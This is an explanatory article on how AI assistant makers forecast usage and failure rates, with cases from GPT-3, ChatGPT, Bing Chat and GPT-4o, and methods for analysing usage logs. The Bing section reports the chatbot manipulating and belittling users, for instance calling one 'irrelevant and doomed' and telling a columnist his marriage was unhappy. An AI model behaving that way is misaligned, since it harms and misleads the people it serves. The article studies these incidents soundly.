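# How the makers of general AI assistants forecast what people will do with them

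## What is being forecast before an assistant launches?

A general assistant is an AI product that accepts almost any request, so its users decide what to use it for. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce plausible replies to whatever someone writes. The organisation that releases an assistant to the public is its deployer. Often the deployer also developed the model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, but it can instead license a model from another organisation.

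Every release involves a forecast, whether or not anyone writes it down. The deployer has to decide which failures to test for, how much computing capacity to buy, and whether to release at all, and those decisions depend on how it expects people to use the product. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to file a report with the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market. The report describes how the model "has been used and is expected to be used" and explains the developer's uncertainties and assumptions about that use. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can rely on the Code's safety chapter to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, according to the Commission.

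The makers of a tax calculator or a spam filter may misjudge how many people will want it, but they know roughly what each customer will do with it, and they can test that one job thousands of times. A general assistant takes requests for a wedding speech, a contract clause, an opinion on a rash and a method for breaking into a server, all through the same text box, and nothing in its design determines how often each will come up. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023), an essay from ChatGPT's first months, attributes the difficulty of predicting use to two properties of such systems. Developers do not build them for a specific context, and anyone with ordinary communication skills can operate them, which removes most of the limits on who the users will be.

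Software engineers faced a milder form of this difficulty before chatbots. They call the list of things users do with a system, together with the probability of each, its operational profile, and they try to test the system in those proportions. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), a Bell Labs paper, describes a large industrial system tested this way. Its engineers predicted how reliable it would be, but measured a different reliability in a beta test, a trial before general release. They attributed the gap to differences in the operational profile, because people used the system in different proportions than the engineers had assumed. Those engineers could at least write out the list of operations, but the list for a general assistant is open-ended, and users keep adding to it after launch.

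### What a deployer wants to know

The first unknown is how many people will use the assistant, what their ages and occupations will be, and which languages they will write in. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and its growth to an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 surprised European legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. Early adopters, who start using a product well before most others do, may also want different things from those who follow.

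Makers also forecast the mix of uses, which is the share of messages or conversations that goes to each purpose, such as coding, writing or personal advice. Once a product is running, its deployer can estimate the mix from usage logs, the records of real conversations and clicks. No logs exist before the first launch, and those available before a later launch come from the old product.

Session length affects both cost, because every reply uses computing time, and safety, because a model that behaves well in its first answer may behave differently after two hours of conversation. Reliance is harder to measure. It covers how far people act on replies without checking them and how far they come to depend on the assistant for decisions or company. A log can show that someone asked about a drug dose, but rarely whether they took it. Misuse, the deliberate pursuit of something harmful, usually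 involves a small share of users, but it is hard to predict from past attempts because these users change their approach when a safeguard stops them.

The remaining quantity, the failure rate, concerns the model, unlike the others, which concern people. It is how often the model does something unwanted within a given kind of use. To measure it, someone has to define the unwanted behaviour and label replies for it. The labeller, called the grader, may be a person or another model.

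### Mix of uses and failure rate

One formula ties the mix of uses to the failure rate:

*overall failure rate = the sum, over all uses, of (share of that use × failure rate in that use)*

A product with a single purpose has one use with a share of 100%, so the sum reduces to that use's failure rate. For a general assistant, every term contains two unknowns, so the deployer can misjudge what people will ask or how the model will respond.

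Suppose a maker expects personal advice to be 1% of conversations, and knows that the model fails in 2% of those and 0.1% of all others. The forecast overall failure rate is 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%. After launch, personal advice makes up 10% of conversations. The table shows the results for one million conversations.

| Use | Failure rate | Forecast share | Forecast failures | Real share | Real failures |
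|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 2% | 1% | 200 | 10% | 2,000 |
| Everything else | 0.1% | 99% | 990 | 90% | 900 |
| All conversations | | 100% | 1,190 (0.12%) | 100% | 2,900 (0.29%) |

The forecast is too low by a factor of 2.4, although every failure rate in it was right. The maker expected about a sixth of the failures to come from personal advice, but more than two thirds do. If 100 million people each hold one conversation a month, the maker has prepared for 119,000 failures a month, but 290,000 occur.

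The case is invented, but the use it describes surprised OpenAI. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that users had started asking ChatGPT for help with intimate personal matters, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus.

A wrong guess about the mix of uses matters more when the failure rates are more unequal. In the example, advice gained nine percentage points of share and fails 1.9 percentage points more often than everything else, which accounts for the whole error of 0.17 percentage points (0.09 × 1.9). If the model had failed equally often at everything, a wrong guess about the mix would not have affected the forecast total. A deployer therefore gains most from knowing the shares of the uses where its model is weakest, even when those shares are small.

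The half of the forecast that was wrong cannot be identified from the overall rate alone. If advice had stayed at 1% of use but the model had failed in 19% of those conversations instead of 2%, the overall rate would again have been about 0.29%. If only the forecast of advice's share of use was wrong, the tests were sound and the maker needs to reweight them and improve the model at advice, whereas a wrong failure rate means the tests themselves were misleading. Errors in the two halves can also cancel, making the overall forecast look more accurate than its parts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) splits its forecast errors along similar lines, into a part from changed conversations and a part from test conditions that did not match the real product, and also reports some cancelling.

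The formula counts a clumsy poem and a dangerous medical answer as one failure each, so a deployer that cares about severity has to compute a separate sum for each kind of failure. The result also depends on how uses are grouped. "Personal advice" includes both questions about haircuts and messages from people in crisis. If messages from people in crisis become more common, the failure rate for advice rises even though the model has not changed. A forecaster could mistake this error about the mix of requests within the category for an error about the model. The mix of uses also depends on the failure rates, since a model that becomes better at giving advice will probably attract more people who want it.

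### The usual checks

Deployers have settled on a fairly standard order of checks before and during a release. OpenAI described its own in the same post, which it wrote after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. With red teaming listed separately from the other safety tests, the sequence runs as follows:

- Offline evaluations put fixed sets of prompts to the model before any user sees it, and estimate failure rates for the uses that the test-writers thought to include.
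- In expert testing, experienced staff talk with the model at length and judge how it behaves, which can expose an unfamiliar kind of failure but gives only a rough idea of its rate.
- In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave, which shows how it fails under attack and leaves open how many users will attack it.
- A small A/B test gives the new version to a random part of the users and compares them with the rest, and so is the first check to bear on both halves, because these users bring their own requests.
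- A gradual release, or staged rollout, extends the new version to successively larger groups with the option to stop between stages, and shows both the mix and the failures among people whom the small test did not reach.

The first three checks all address the failure-rate half of the forecast. No step before the A/B test measures what people will ask, so developers assume a mix of uses when they choose which prompts to test and how much weight to give each. OpenAI calls its offline evaluations "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". The accuracy of that proxy depends on how closely the test prompts match the requests that arrive. OpenAI's safety evaluations had a narrower aim, and the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user.

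An A/B test samples people who already use the product, so if the new version attracts different kinds of users, the test misses their requests. A company launching its first assistant has no existing users to sample.

The European Commission's Code lists much the same tools. Its examples of model evaluation include benchmarks, red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, and it asks for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. It treats gradual access as a safety measure, with the developer widening access as evidence from real use comes in. After release, the developer may collect user feedback, analyse logs in ways that protect privacy, and watch public forums for patterns of use. The Code also goes further than OpenAI's list on what people will do. Developers are to gather information that does not depend on the model, through market analyses,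 surveys and interviews with lay people, for example. When they review their safety procedures, at least once a year, they have to consider how they expect people to use their models over the next 12 months.

### The terms of the EU AI Act

European law has its own vocabulary for expected use, in which "deployer" doesn't have its everyday meaning. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, paid or free. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity. So OpenAI is legally the provider of ChatGPT, though most people would say it deploys it. A hospital that gives its staff Copilot is a deployer, while someone at home who asks ChatGPT about a divorce is neither.

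The "intended purpose" of a system is the use the provider intends for it, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The intended purpose largely determines which systems count as "high-risk", and the Act imposes its heavier duties on those systems.

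The idea of an "intended purpose" comes from product-safety law, where a drill or a pacemaker has a purpose that its maker can state. The news service MLex writes in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that the idea "sits oddly" with general-purpose AI. If the provider of a general assistant declares a broad purpose, nearly every use falls within it and almost nothing counts as misuse. If the declared purpose is narrow, much of what people really do is misuse on paper. Neither declaration is a forecast of how often people will put the assistant to any particular use.

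Helberger and Diakopoulos made the legal version of this argument in 2023, while the Act was still a draft. They wrote that because users decide how to use an assistant, the duties for high-risk systems might begin only after someone had used it in a high-risk way, which would be too late. Treating every such assistant as high-risk because someone might use it that way could over-regulate them. They proposed a separate category for general-purpose systems, with continuous monitoring for risks that nobody could list in advance.

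Legislators took a related route when they revised the EU's AI Act during negotiations and added separate rules for general-purpose AI. A commentary in Tech Policy Press cites this revision in response to the charge that ChatGPT made the Act obsolete. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes two sets of rules, one for systems according to their risks and one for general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The rules for models avoid the question of purpose, but an assistant is also a system, so regulators still have to ask what it is for.

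Lawyers and officials disagree about who defines a general assistant's intended purpose under the EU's AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper (2026), discussing ChatGPT and Copilot by name, reads the Act to mean that the user does, since the user determines the specific use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the provider responsible for excluding high-risk uses. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses, the Commission will treat them as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. Article 3 favours the Commission's reading, since it defines purpose by what the provider intends. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court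 of Justice can settle the question. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the date for the final version of the guidelines.

A July 2026 amendment relies less on purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept both definitions but added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems whose makers intend that result. It also applies when the result is unintended, if the design makes it "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. For this kind of harm, a provider cannot rely on its own intentions and has to work out beforehand what its users are likely to try.

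## Where has real use departed from what makers expected?

OpenAI and Microsoft have both described launches in which people used a product in ways the company had not planned for. The best-documented cases run from GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Blog posts from the time record fairly well what users did, but much of the evidence about what staff expected comes from interviews they gave months or years later, when they already knew the outcome.

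### GPT-3, 2020 to 2022

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to developers and researchers through an API, an interface that lets other companies build a model into their own products. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes how OpenAI's research since 2018 on malicious uses of AI shaped its preparations. Its usage rules and detection systems first targeted risks that its own and outside researchers had suggested, such as misleading political content. OpenAI paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The people behind earlier operations had written long misleading texts by hand. OpenAI assumed that anyone automating the work would also want long texts, so it capped the length of GPT-3's output.

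OpenAI later stopped hundreds of actors misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some wrote spam promoting dubious medical products, and others role-played racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated some of this misuse and had underestimated how common the rest would be.

OpenAI tracked what customers were doing by reviewing their applications and limiting how much text they could generate. In one of its pilots, it let a small number of customers produce long texts and learned that the length limits had little effect on violations of its rules. It came to believe that short posts could be the greater risk because they can amplify misleading content or draw people to it.

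OpenAI redirected its detection work towards the misuse it was finding. It built classifiers (programs that label text) to detect erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It also began writing its own safety tests, because academic tests often did not reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some academic tests used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking for free text. Others used prompts in a different style from real ones, or left out kinds of output that tended to accompany misuse. The academic tests were therefore a poor guide to what people would ask for. They were also a poor guide to how often the model would fail, because a failure rate measured on multiple-choice questions may not hold for open ones.

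This evidence does not establish that influence operations were rare. OpenAI did not publish a breakdown of the hundreds of actors, and bulk spam is probably easier to spot than a competent influence operation, which tries to stay hidden. The result on output length is better supported, because OpenAI changed the limit and observed what happened. But OpenAI had picked the pilot customers, and they are unlikely to have included anyone running a covert campaign.

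### OpenAI's coding tool and meeting bot, 2022

Because OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, it got feedback from the people using them only through developers, and every change to a model could break those developers' products. So in 2022 a group of volunteers at the company began building prototypes for the public. Nick Turley, who leads ChatGPT, gave this account in Rachitsky's podcast interview *Inside ChatGPT*, recorded in August 2025.

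One prototype was a coding tool and another was a bot that joined meetings. With each, the team assumed that people would want help with one kind of work. But whenever they tested one, Turley told Rachitsky, people wanted to use it for "all this other stuff". After a couple of months the volunteers gave up on specialised products and decided to release something open-ended, partly to find out what people would use it for.

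Forbes gave a less flattering account in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It reported that OpenAI had shelved its chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on products for particular fields, then returned to it in November because those products had failed to catch on among its own staff. In both accounts, OpenAI learned from a trial with a few people that the specialised tools were a poor guess, before it had customers who depended on them.

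### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI called the open-ended product a "low-key research preview". Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told the investment firm a16z that OpenAI originally intended to use researchers' feedback to make GPT-4, its next model, safer and more reliable. Turley remembers a broader aim of learning what people wanted from an assistant. He said on the BG2Pod podcast that the plan was to wind the product down after a month.

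In an internal poll, most staff predictions for the number of users fell between 10,000 and 50,000, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), and colleagues dismissed a suggestion of one million as wildly optimistic. Willison (2023) quotes another account, in which the highest guess in a betting pool on first-week users was 100,000.

OpenAI had reasons to expect little interest in its new chatbot. It had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier that year and attracted almost no attention. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for months, and the new version scored about the same on the company's tests. About 50 friends and relatives had tried the prototype, and one researcher recalls that roughly 10% of them used it every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Overall use seemed modest at the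 time, but the team later saw it as a sign that people would keep using the chatbot.

Doubts continued until the night before launch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the company's podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that co-founder Ilya Sutskever had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen attributes the misjudgement to model builders getting used to each new ability so quickly that they cannot imagine seeing it for the first time.

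Most of this evidence concerned the quality of the model. The 50 testers showed how some people would use it, but they all knew someone at OpenAI, so their behaviour was little help in predicting how many strangers would sign up. The main change from existing products was how people accessed the technology. Murati said that the technology behind ChatGPT was fundamentally the same as what OpenAI already offered through its API, but that the public's reaction was totally different.

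ChatGPT passed a million users within five days, 20 to 100 times what most staff had guessed. Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours. Turley first thought the dashboard was broken. On the second day he attributed the numbers to a local craze in Japan, on the third he thought the product was going viral but would soon fade, and by the fourth he no longer expected it to fade. At the Christmas party, Sam Altman, the chief executive, was still predicting that interest would die down.

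Turley spent the following weeks in back-to-back user interviews. He normally stops interviewing when he can predict what the next person will say, but with ChatGPT he never could, because people kept describing new uses. He had thought of it as a "worky product", a productivity tool for things like taxes at home and projects at the office. He did not describe people turning to it for everyday advice and help with relationships until 2025, a shift that OpenAI also reported in its post on the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

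OpenAI had not prepared to run a large service. It ran out of processors and database connections, and for the first weeks it showed visitors an error page. In February 2023 it introduced a $20 monthly subscription, which Turley says became urgent because demand kept crashing the service. He chose the price after sending a four-question form to users on Discord, as Willison (2025) quotes him. OpenAI also enlarged the team and built a data science group to work out what people were using the product for.

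Staff have retold these stories many times and have probably come to exaggerate how unexpected ChatGPT's success was. But the company's behaviour at the time supports their claim to have been surprised. It launched a free product just before a holiday, with too few servers, and Altman called it an early demo when he announced it. John Schulman, the co-founder who had pushed for the release, was less surprised than most. He said in March 2023 that he had expected ChatGPT to be intuitive and to gain a following, but not to become mainstream.

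### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot built with OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The company expected people to use the chat to search, get fuller answers and refine their questions. It had been testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India since late 2020, under the codename Sydney. Its president, Brad Smith, said that researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms before release. Microsoft has also said that it ran a joint safety board with OpenAI, with procedures dating from 2021, to review powerful models such as GPT-4 before release.

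The review process may have been less thorough than that description suggests. According to a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval from its joint safety committee with OpenAI.

Microsoft opened a public preview of the new Bing to selected people in more than 169 countries. After a week, it reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that people were using chat for "social entertainment" and for general discovery of the world. It said it "didn't fully envision" this use. Some sessions had lasted two hours. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone.

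Microsoft explained its Bing chatbot's unexpected replies by saying that a long conversation could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. In the best-known example, the chatbot declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and told him that his marriage was unhappy.

Some failures happened during expected use. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from that month, describes a user who asked for showtimes for the latest *Avatar* film. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the film had not come out, then demanded an apology. Microsoft had correctly expected people to ask a search engine this kind of question, but had misjudged how the model would respond.

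The company had usage data from the preview, feedback from users and extensive press coverage. It responded by limiting conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. It soon raised the limits to six and 60. The cap prevented long conversations but didn't improve the model's behaviour in them. In the formula for the overall failure rate, this means cutting the share of a risky use to zero and leaving its failure rate unchanged.

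In a second *The new Bing & Edge* post, Microsoft justified the cap by noting that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But trouble could begin at 15 turns, and 50 messages make 25 turns if questions and replies are counted separately. The share of conversations at risk was therefore at least 1%, and probably higher.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". A user in India had already reported something very similar. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after Gupta compared it with a robot named Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant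 and doomed’*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft did not comment on them, but confirmed that Sydney was a forerunner of the new Bing and that it had run tests in India. Willison (2023) found the same arguing and manipulation in the thread as in the February reports.

Another user on the forum wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* that the customer service representative who answered did not seem to know which product the user meant. In February 2023 Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints.

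The forum thread is good evidence that Microsoft could have known about the problem before launch, but weaker evidence that anyone who could have delayed the launch did know. Parakhin's correction suggests that the complaint reached the company and went no further. Scott's remark could also be literally true, since Gupta encountered the behaviour in a field trial, not a laboratory. The Indian trial had used earlier models, so a team that read the complaint might have assumed that the new model had fixed the problem. Matsakis argues that executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts but should have known how chatbots behave when provoked. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its Twitter chatbot, Tay, in less than a day after it began posting racist and sexist messages.

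### The removal of GPT-4o, August 2025

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o, the model most people had been using in ChatGPT. It expected them to welcome the change, or not to notice which model they had. In the interview with Rachitsky, recorded the day before the launch, Turley said average users "probably don't even think about the model that powers the product". GPT-5 had better test scores, and staff who had been using it liked how it felt. People had also long criticised the menu for choosing between models, and Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* reports that Turley gave simplicity as the reason for dropping GPT-4o.

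Many users were angry about losing GPT-4o, and some were grieving. One wrote on Reddit that it had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life", in a post that received 10,000 upvotes. People complained in public within days, so OpenAI could see the problem without usage logs. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* recounts that Altman promised that same weekend to bring GPT-4o back, raise the limits on GPT-5's slower reasoning mode, and show people which model was answering them. The restored model was available only to paying subscribers.

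Turley called the removal "a miss" in an interview with Heath, in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. He said the "level of attachment" had surprised him and promised that OpenAI would give notice before removing models in future. Even with notice, some users were still attached enough to GPT-4o to begin building their own versions as the company prepared to retire it in February 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

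OpenAI already knew most of what it needed to foresee this. In the same interview where he said that people hardly think about the model, Turley described users who felt that ChatGPT had saved their marriage and who treated it as "a buddy to talk to about really difficult things". OpenAI's early testing of GPT-4o had also shown signs of attachment. The company apparently missed that people who confide in an assistant may become attached to the way a particular model talks, so that replacing it with a better one feels like a loss.

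Turley may still have been right about the average user, since upvotes on a post don't measure what share of 700 million weekly users agreed with it. But the average was the wrong basis for this decision, because if only one user in a thousand depended on GPT-4o, that would have been 700,000 people.

### Kinds of error

These cases contain several different mistakes, and each would have taken a different kind of information to prevent.

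| Error | Examples | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A feared use stayed rarer than expected | Influence operations using long texts from GPT-3 (probable) | Counts of attempted misuse, including the concealed kind |
| An unplanned use became common | Medical spam on GPT-3, social entertainment on Bing, personal advice on ChatGPT | Trials in which people could ask for anything |
| A known use ran longer or deeper than tested | Bing sessions of 15 or more questions, attachment to GPT-4o | Tests that lasted as long as real use |
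| Decision-makers missed or ignored a warning | The forum complaint about Sydney | A route from customer support to the launch team |
| Demand far exceeded the forecast | ChatGPT's first week | A trial among people with no link to the company |

Overestimating a feared use is the hardest of these errors to establish, because a safeguard that works also makes the misuse rare. A company that sees few influence operations may have worried too much, or it may have discouraged them. It can find out by relaxing the safeguard for some users and comparing the results, as OpenAI did with its length limits. That is reasonable for a limit on text length but not for a safeguard against weapons instructions. The drawbacks of this error are also easy to overlook. OpenAI's limit on long texts harmed nobody, but it inconvenienced customers with legitimate uses for them, and the focus on long political texts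 left OpenAI with less attention for spam.

When an unplanned use becomes common, the forecast mix of uses was wrong, and the tests are usually incomplete too. A company that does not expect people to use its assistant for social entertainment writes few test conversations of that kind, so it has no failure rate for that use when it becomes common.

Errors about how long or how heavily people will use an assistant are easier to miss than errors about what they will use it for. A maker can predict the share of every category of use correctly and still be wrong about how often the assistant will fail, because it measured the failure rate in short conversations and applied it to long ones. Microsoft knew that people would chat with Bing, but it treated the thirtieth question in a conversation as the same use as the third. Similarly, the category of personal advice covered both occasional questions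 to GPT-4o and months of reliance on it.

A test had already produced the information in the complaint about Sydney, so more testing would not have helped. A team that expects 50,000 users and gets a million has to deal with 20 times as many failures as it expected, even if it was right about everything else. The overall failure rate doesn't show this increase because it is a proportion.

### The effect of selection

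A list of cases like this cannot show how often makers are wrong, because companies and journalists write about surprises and rarely about assistants that people used as expected. *Bing Unbound* similarly observes that most commentary on chatbots concerns their failures, though the vast majority of their replies are harmless. In the week that Bing's outbursts made the news, 71% of users' ratings of its answers were positive.

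The same sources also mention correct forecasts, usually in passing. The ChatGPT team thought people would probably want to look back at old conversations. ChatGPT launched without a way to do this, and it was the first feature users asked for. OpenAI's staff also worried that people would try to trick ChatGPT into breaking its rules, and spent much of the final two weeks before release testing for this. Users did get around its filters soon after release.

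Selection also hides some errors, because some never come to light and a company may keep quiet about others. OpenAI asked in its 2022 post what kinds of safety incidents it might still be missing. The surprises that companies volunteer also tend to be less embarrassing. OpenAI loses nothing by admitting that it underestimated its own product, and Microsoft presented social entertainment as an example of new technology finding its market. The forum complaint became widely known because an outsider noticed it.

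Companies can also use these surprises to argue for releasing early and learning from the public, which competition also gives them reason to do. Turley argues that with AI "you really have to ship to understand what is even possible", and Microsoft wrote that it could not develop the new Bing solely in the lab. They have a point, since no trial with 50 friends would have predicted ChatGPT's first week. But the coding prototype and the complaint about Sydney show that small trials before a full launch can reveal a lot, if someone looks at the results.

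Measuring how often makers are right would require forecasts written before launch and published whether or not they proved correct. The only numerical pre-launch predictions among these cases are guesses that OpenAI's staff made for fun.

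## How do usage logs show what people do with an assistant?

Once an assistant is running, its deployer can look up what people ask instead of guessing. By June 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day on its individual plans, far too many for researchers to read. Many also contained medical details, work secrets or other things users would not want a stranger to see. Companies therefore have language models read the conversations, and their researchers see only the totals.

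Deployers sort the conversations in usage logs by topic in two main ways. They can write a list of topics in advance and have a model assign each message to one of them, as in OpenAI's main study of ChatGPT. Or they can have software group similar conversations first and name the groups afterwards, which is what Anthropic built a system called Clio to do.

### Sorting messages into a fixed list

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues took a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations, mostly from May 2024 to June 2025, and picked one message from each. A program removed names and other personal details, and then a small language model read the message along with up to ten earlier ones and assigned it to one of 24 categories, such as translation, tutoring or computer programming. The model needs the earlier messages because a message like "10 more" means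 nothing without the request before it. The researchers saw the labels but never the messages.

The 24 categories fall into seven broad topics. A question about the Boston Marathon's qualifying times counts as "seeking information" because the answer is the same for everyone, while a request for a training plan tailored to one runner counts as "practical guidance". Separate classifiers labelled each message by whether it was related to paid work, and by whether the user was asking for information, wanted a task done or was just expressing something.

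All these labels are guesses about what the user wanted. No record of the user's real intention exists, so the team compared the model's labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations.

The shares also depend on what the researchers count. Suppose nine people ask an assistant one question each and a tenth sends it 91 messages of role play. Role play is then 10% of conversations but 91% of messages. A deployer buying computing capacity needs the share of messages, while one that wants to know how many people role-play with the assistant needs the share of conversations. Taking one message from each conversation, as Chatterji and colleagues did, gives a single question as much weight as a two-hour session. They adjusted their results for the number of messages sent each day, but that does not correct for the length of conversations.

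### Finding groups from the bottom up

A fixed list only covers the uses that someone thought to put on it. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that starts with no topics at all. It works in five steps:

1. Clio extracts attributes from each conversation. A program counts the turns, and a language model identifies the language and summarises what the user wanted.
2. It turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into clusters, placing each one in the cluster whose average is nearest. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, which can run into the thousands.
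3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, for example 1,000 small clusters within 100 larger ones within ten broad categories.
5. Analysts explore the result as a map or a tree. They can colour the clusters by another attribute, such as language or how often the model refused.

In one example, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' complaints against England. Clio put it in a cluster of multiple-choice questions on history and politics. That cluster was part of a larger one for multiple-choice questions on any subject, which was part of a broad category for academic and educational work.

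The analyst chooses how many clusters k-means produces, so the number of clusters doesn't show how many uses exist. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations vary gradually rather than forming separate groups, which makes the borders between clusters partly arbitrary.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that summarises conversations is instructed to leave out private information. Clio then discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or accounts. The model that writes the cluster descriptions is also instructed to leave out private information, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains it. In a test on 5,000 conversations, a language model found information that could identify a person or a small group in about 10% of the original texts, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. That model had scored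 98% on examples with known answers.

To check whether Clio sorts conversations correctly, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Clio formed the small clusters unaided, but the researchers gave it the 20 correct topics to assign them to, so the 94% measures how well it sorts conversations, not whether it can come up with the right topics. When Clio created its own topics, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a mixed category that also included fixing technology problems.

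Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of conversations about harmful subjects, the kind a safety team most needs to count. The researchers think this was partly because Claude's reluctance to write such material made the test conversations worse, and partly because some topics overlapped.

Invented conversations are probably easier to sort than real ones, because Claude wrote each to fit one topic. People also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests. This is a weakness for forecasting, because Bing's chatbot also went wrong in long conversations.

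Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. The first step accounted for $45 of that. At this price, a deployer can afford to run the analysis often and with different questions.

Anthropic (2026) reports that if one of those questions is badly worded, it can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Its staff rewrite their questions many times over several weeks to deal with this. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each.

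A Stanford University group found that in over half of the Claude conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. A deployer relying on that research would have underestimated how much harm a wrong answer could do. The exact share is uncertain because Claude itself classified which tasks were consequential.

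### What people used ChatGPT and Claude for

In the 2025 study, nearly 80% of ChatGPT use fell into three topics: practical guidance, seeking information and writing. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. OpenAI has since published newer figures in a dataset that Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, released on 26 October. It covers a million messages a month from adults with individual accounts. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files and reported these shares:

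| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

According to *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026), seeking information and writing now each account for roughly one message in five. The three most common topics together make up about 70% of messages. A deployer that planned its 2026 tests around July 2024 usage would have given writing too much weight and images far too little.

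The new figures differ from those in the 2025 study, even though OpenAI used the same classifier instructions for both. In the study, 53% of messages in June 2024 were unrelated to work. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the share in the new series was 48.4% in July 2024. With a million messages, the sampling error is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the gap of nearly five points probably comes mostly from how OpenAI selected, weighted or labelled the messages. OpenAI also adds some random noise to protect privacy and withholds figures for very small groups. Forecasters should measure trends within one series, because a large sample does not remove errors from selection, weighting or labelling.

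Claude's users have been more technical. In October 2024, Clio found that coding was the leading use of Claude.ai, the consumer version of the assistant. In the figures Willison reproduced, web and mobile app development was the largest category at 10.4% of conversations, ahead of content creation at 9.2% and academic research and writing at 7.2%. Machine learning and cloud infrastructure made up another 10%.

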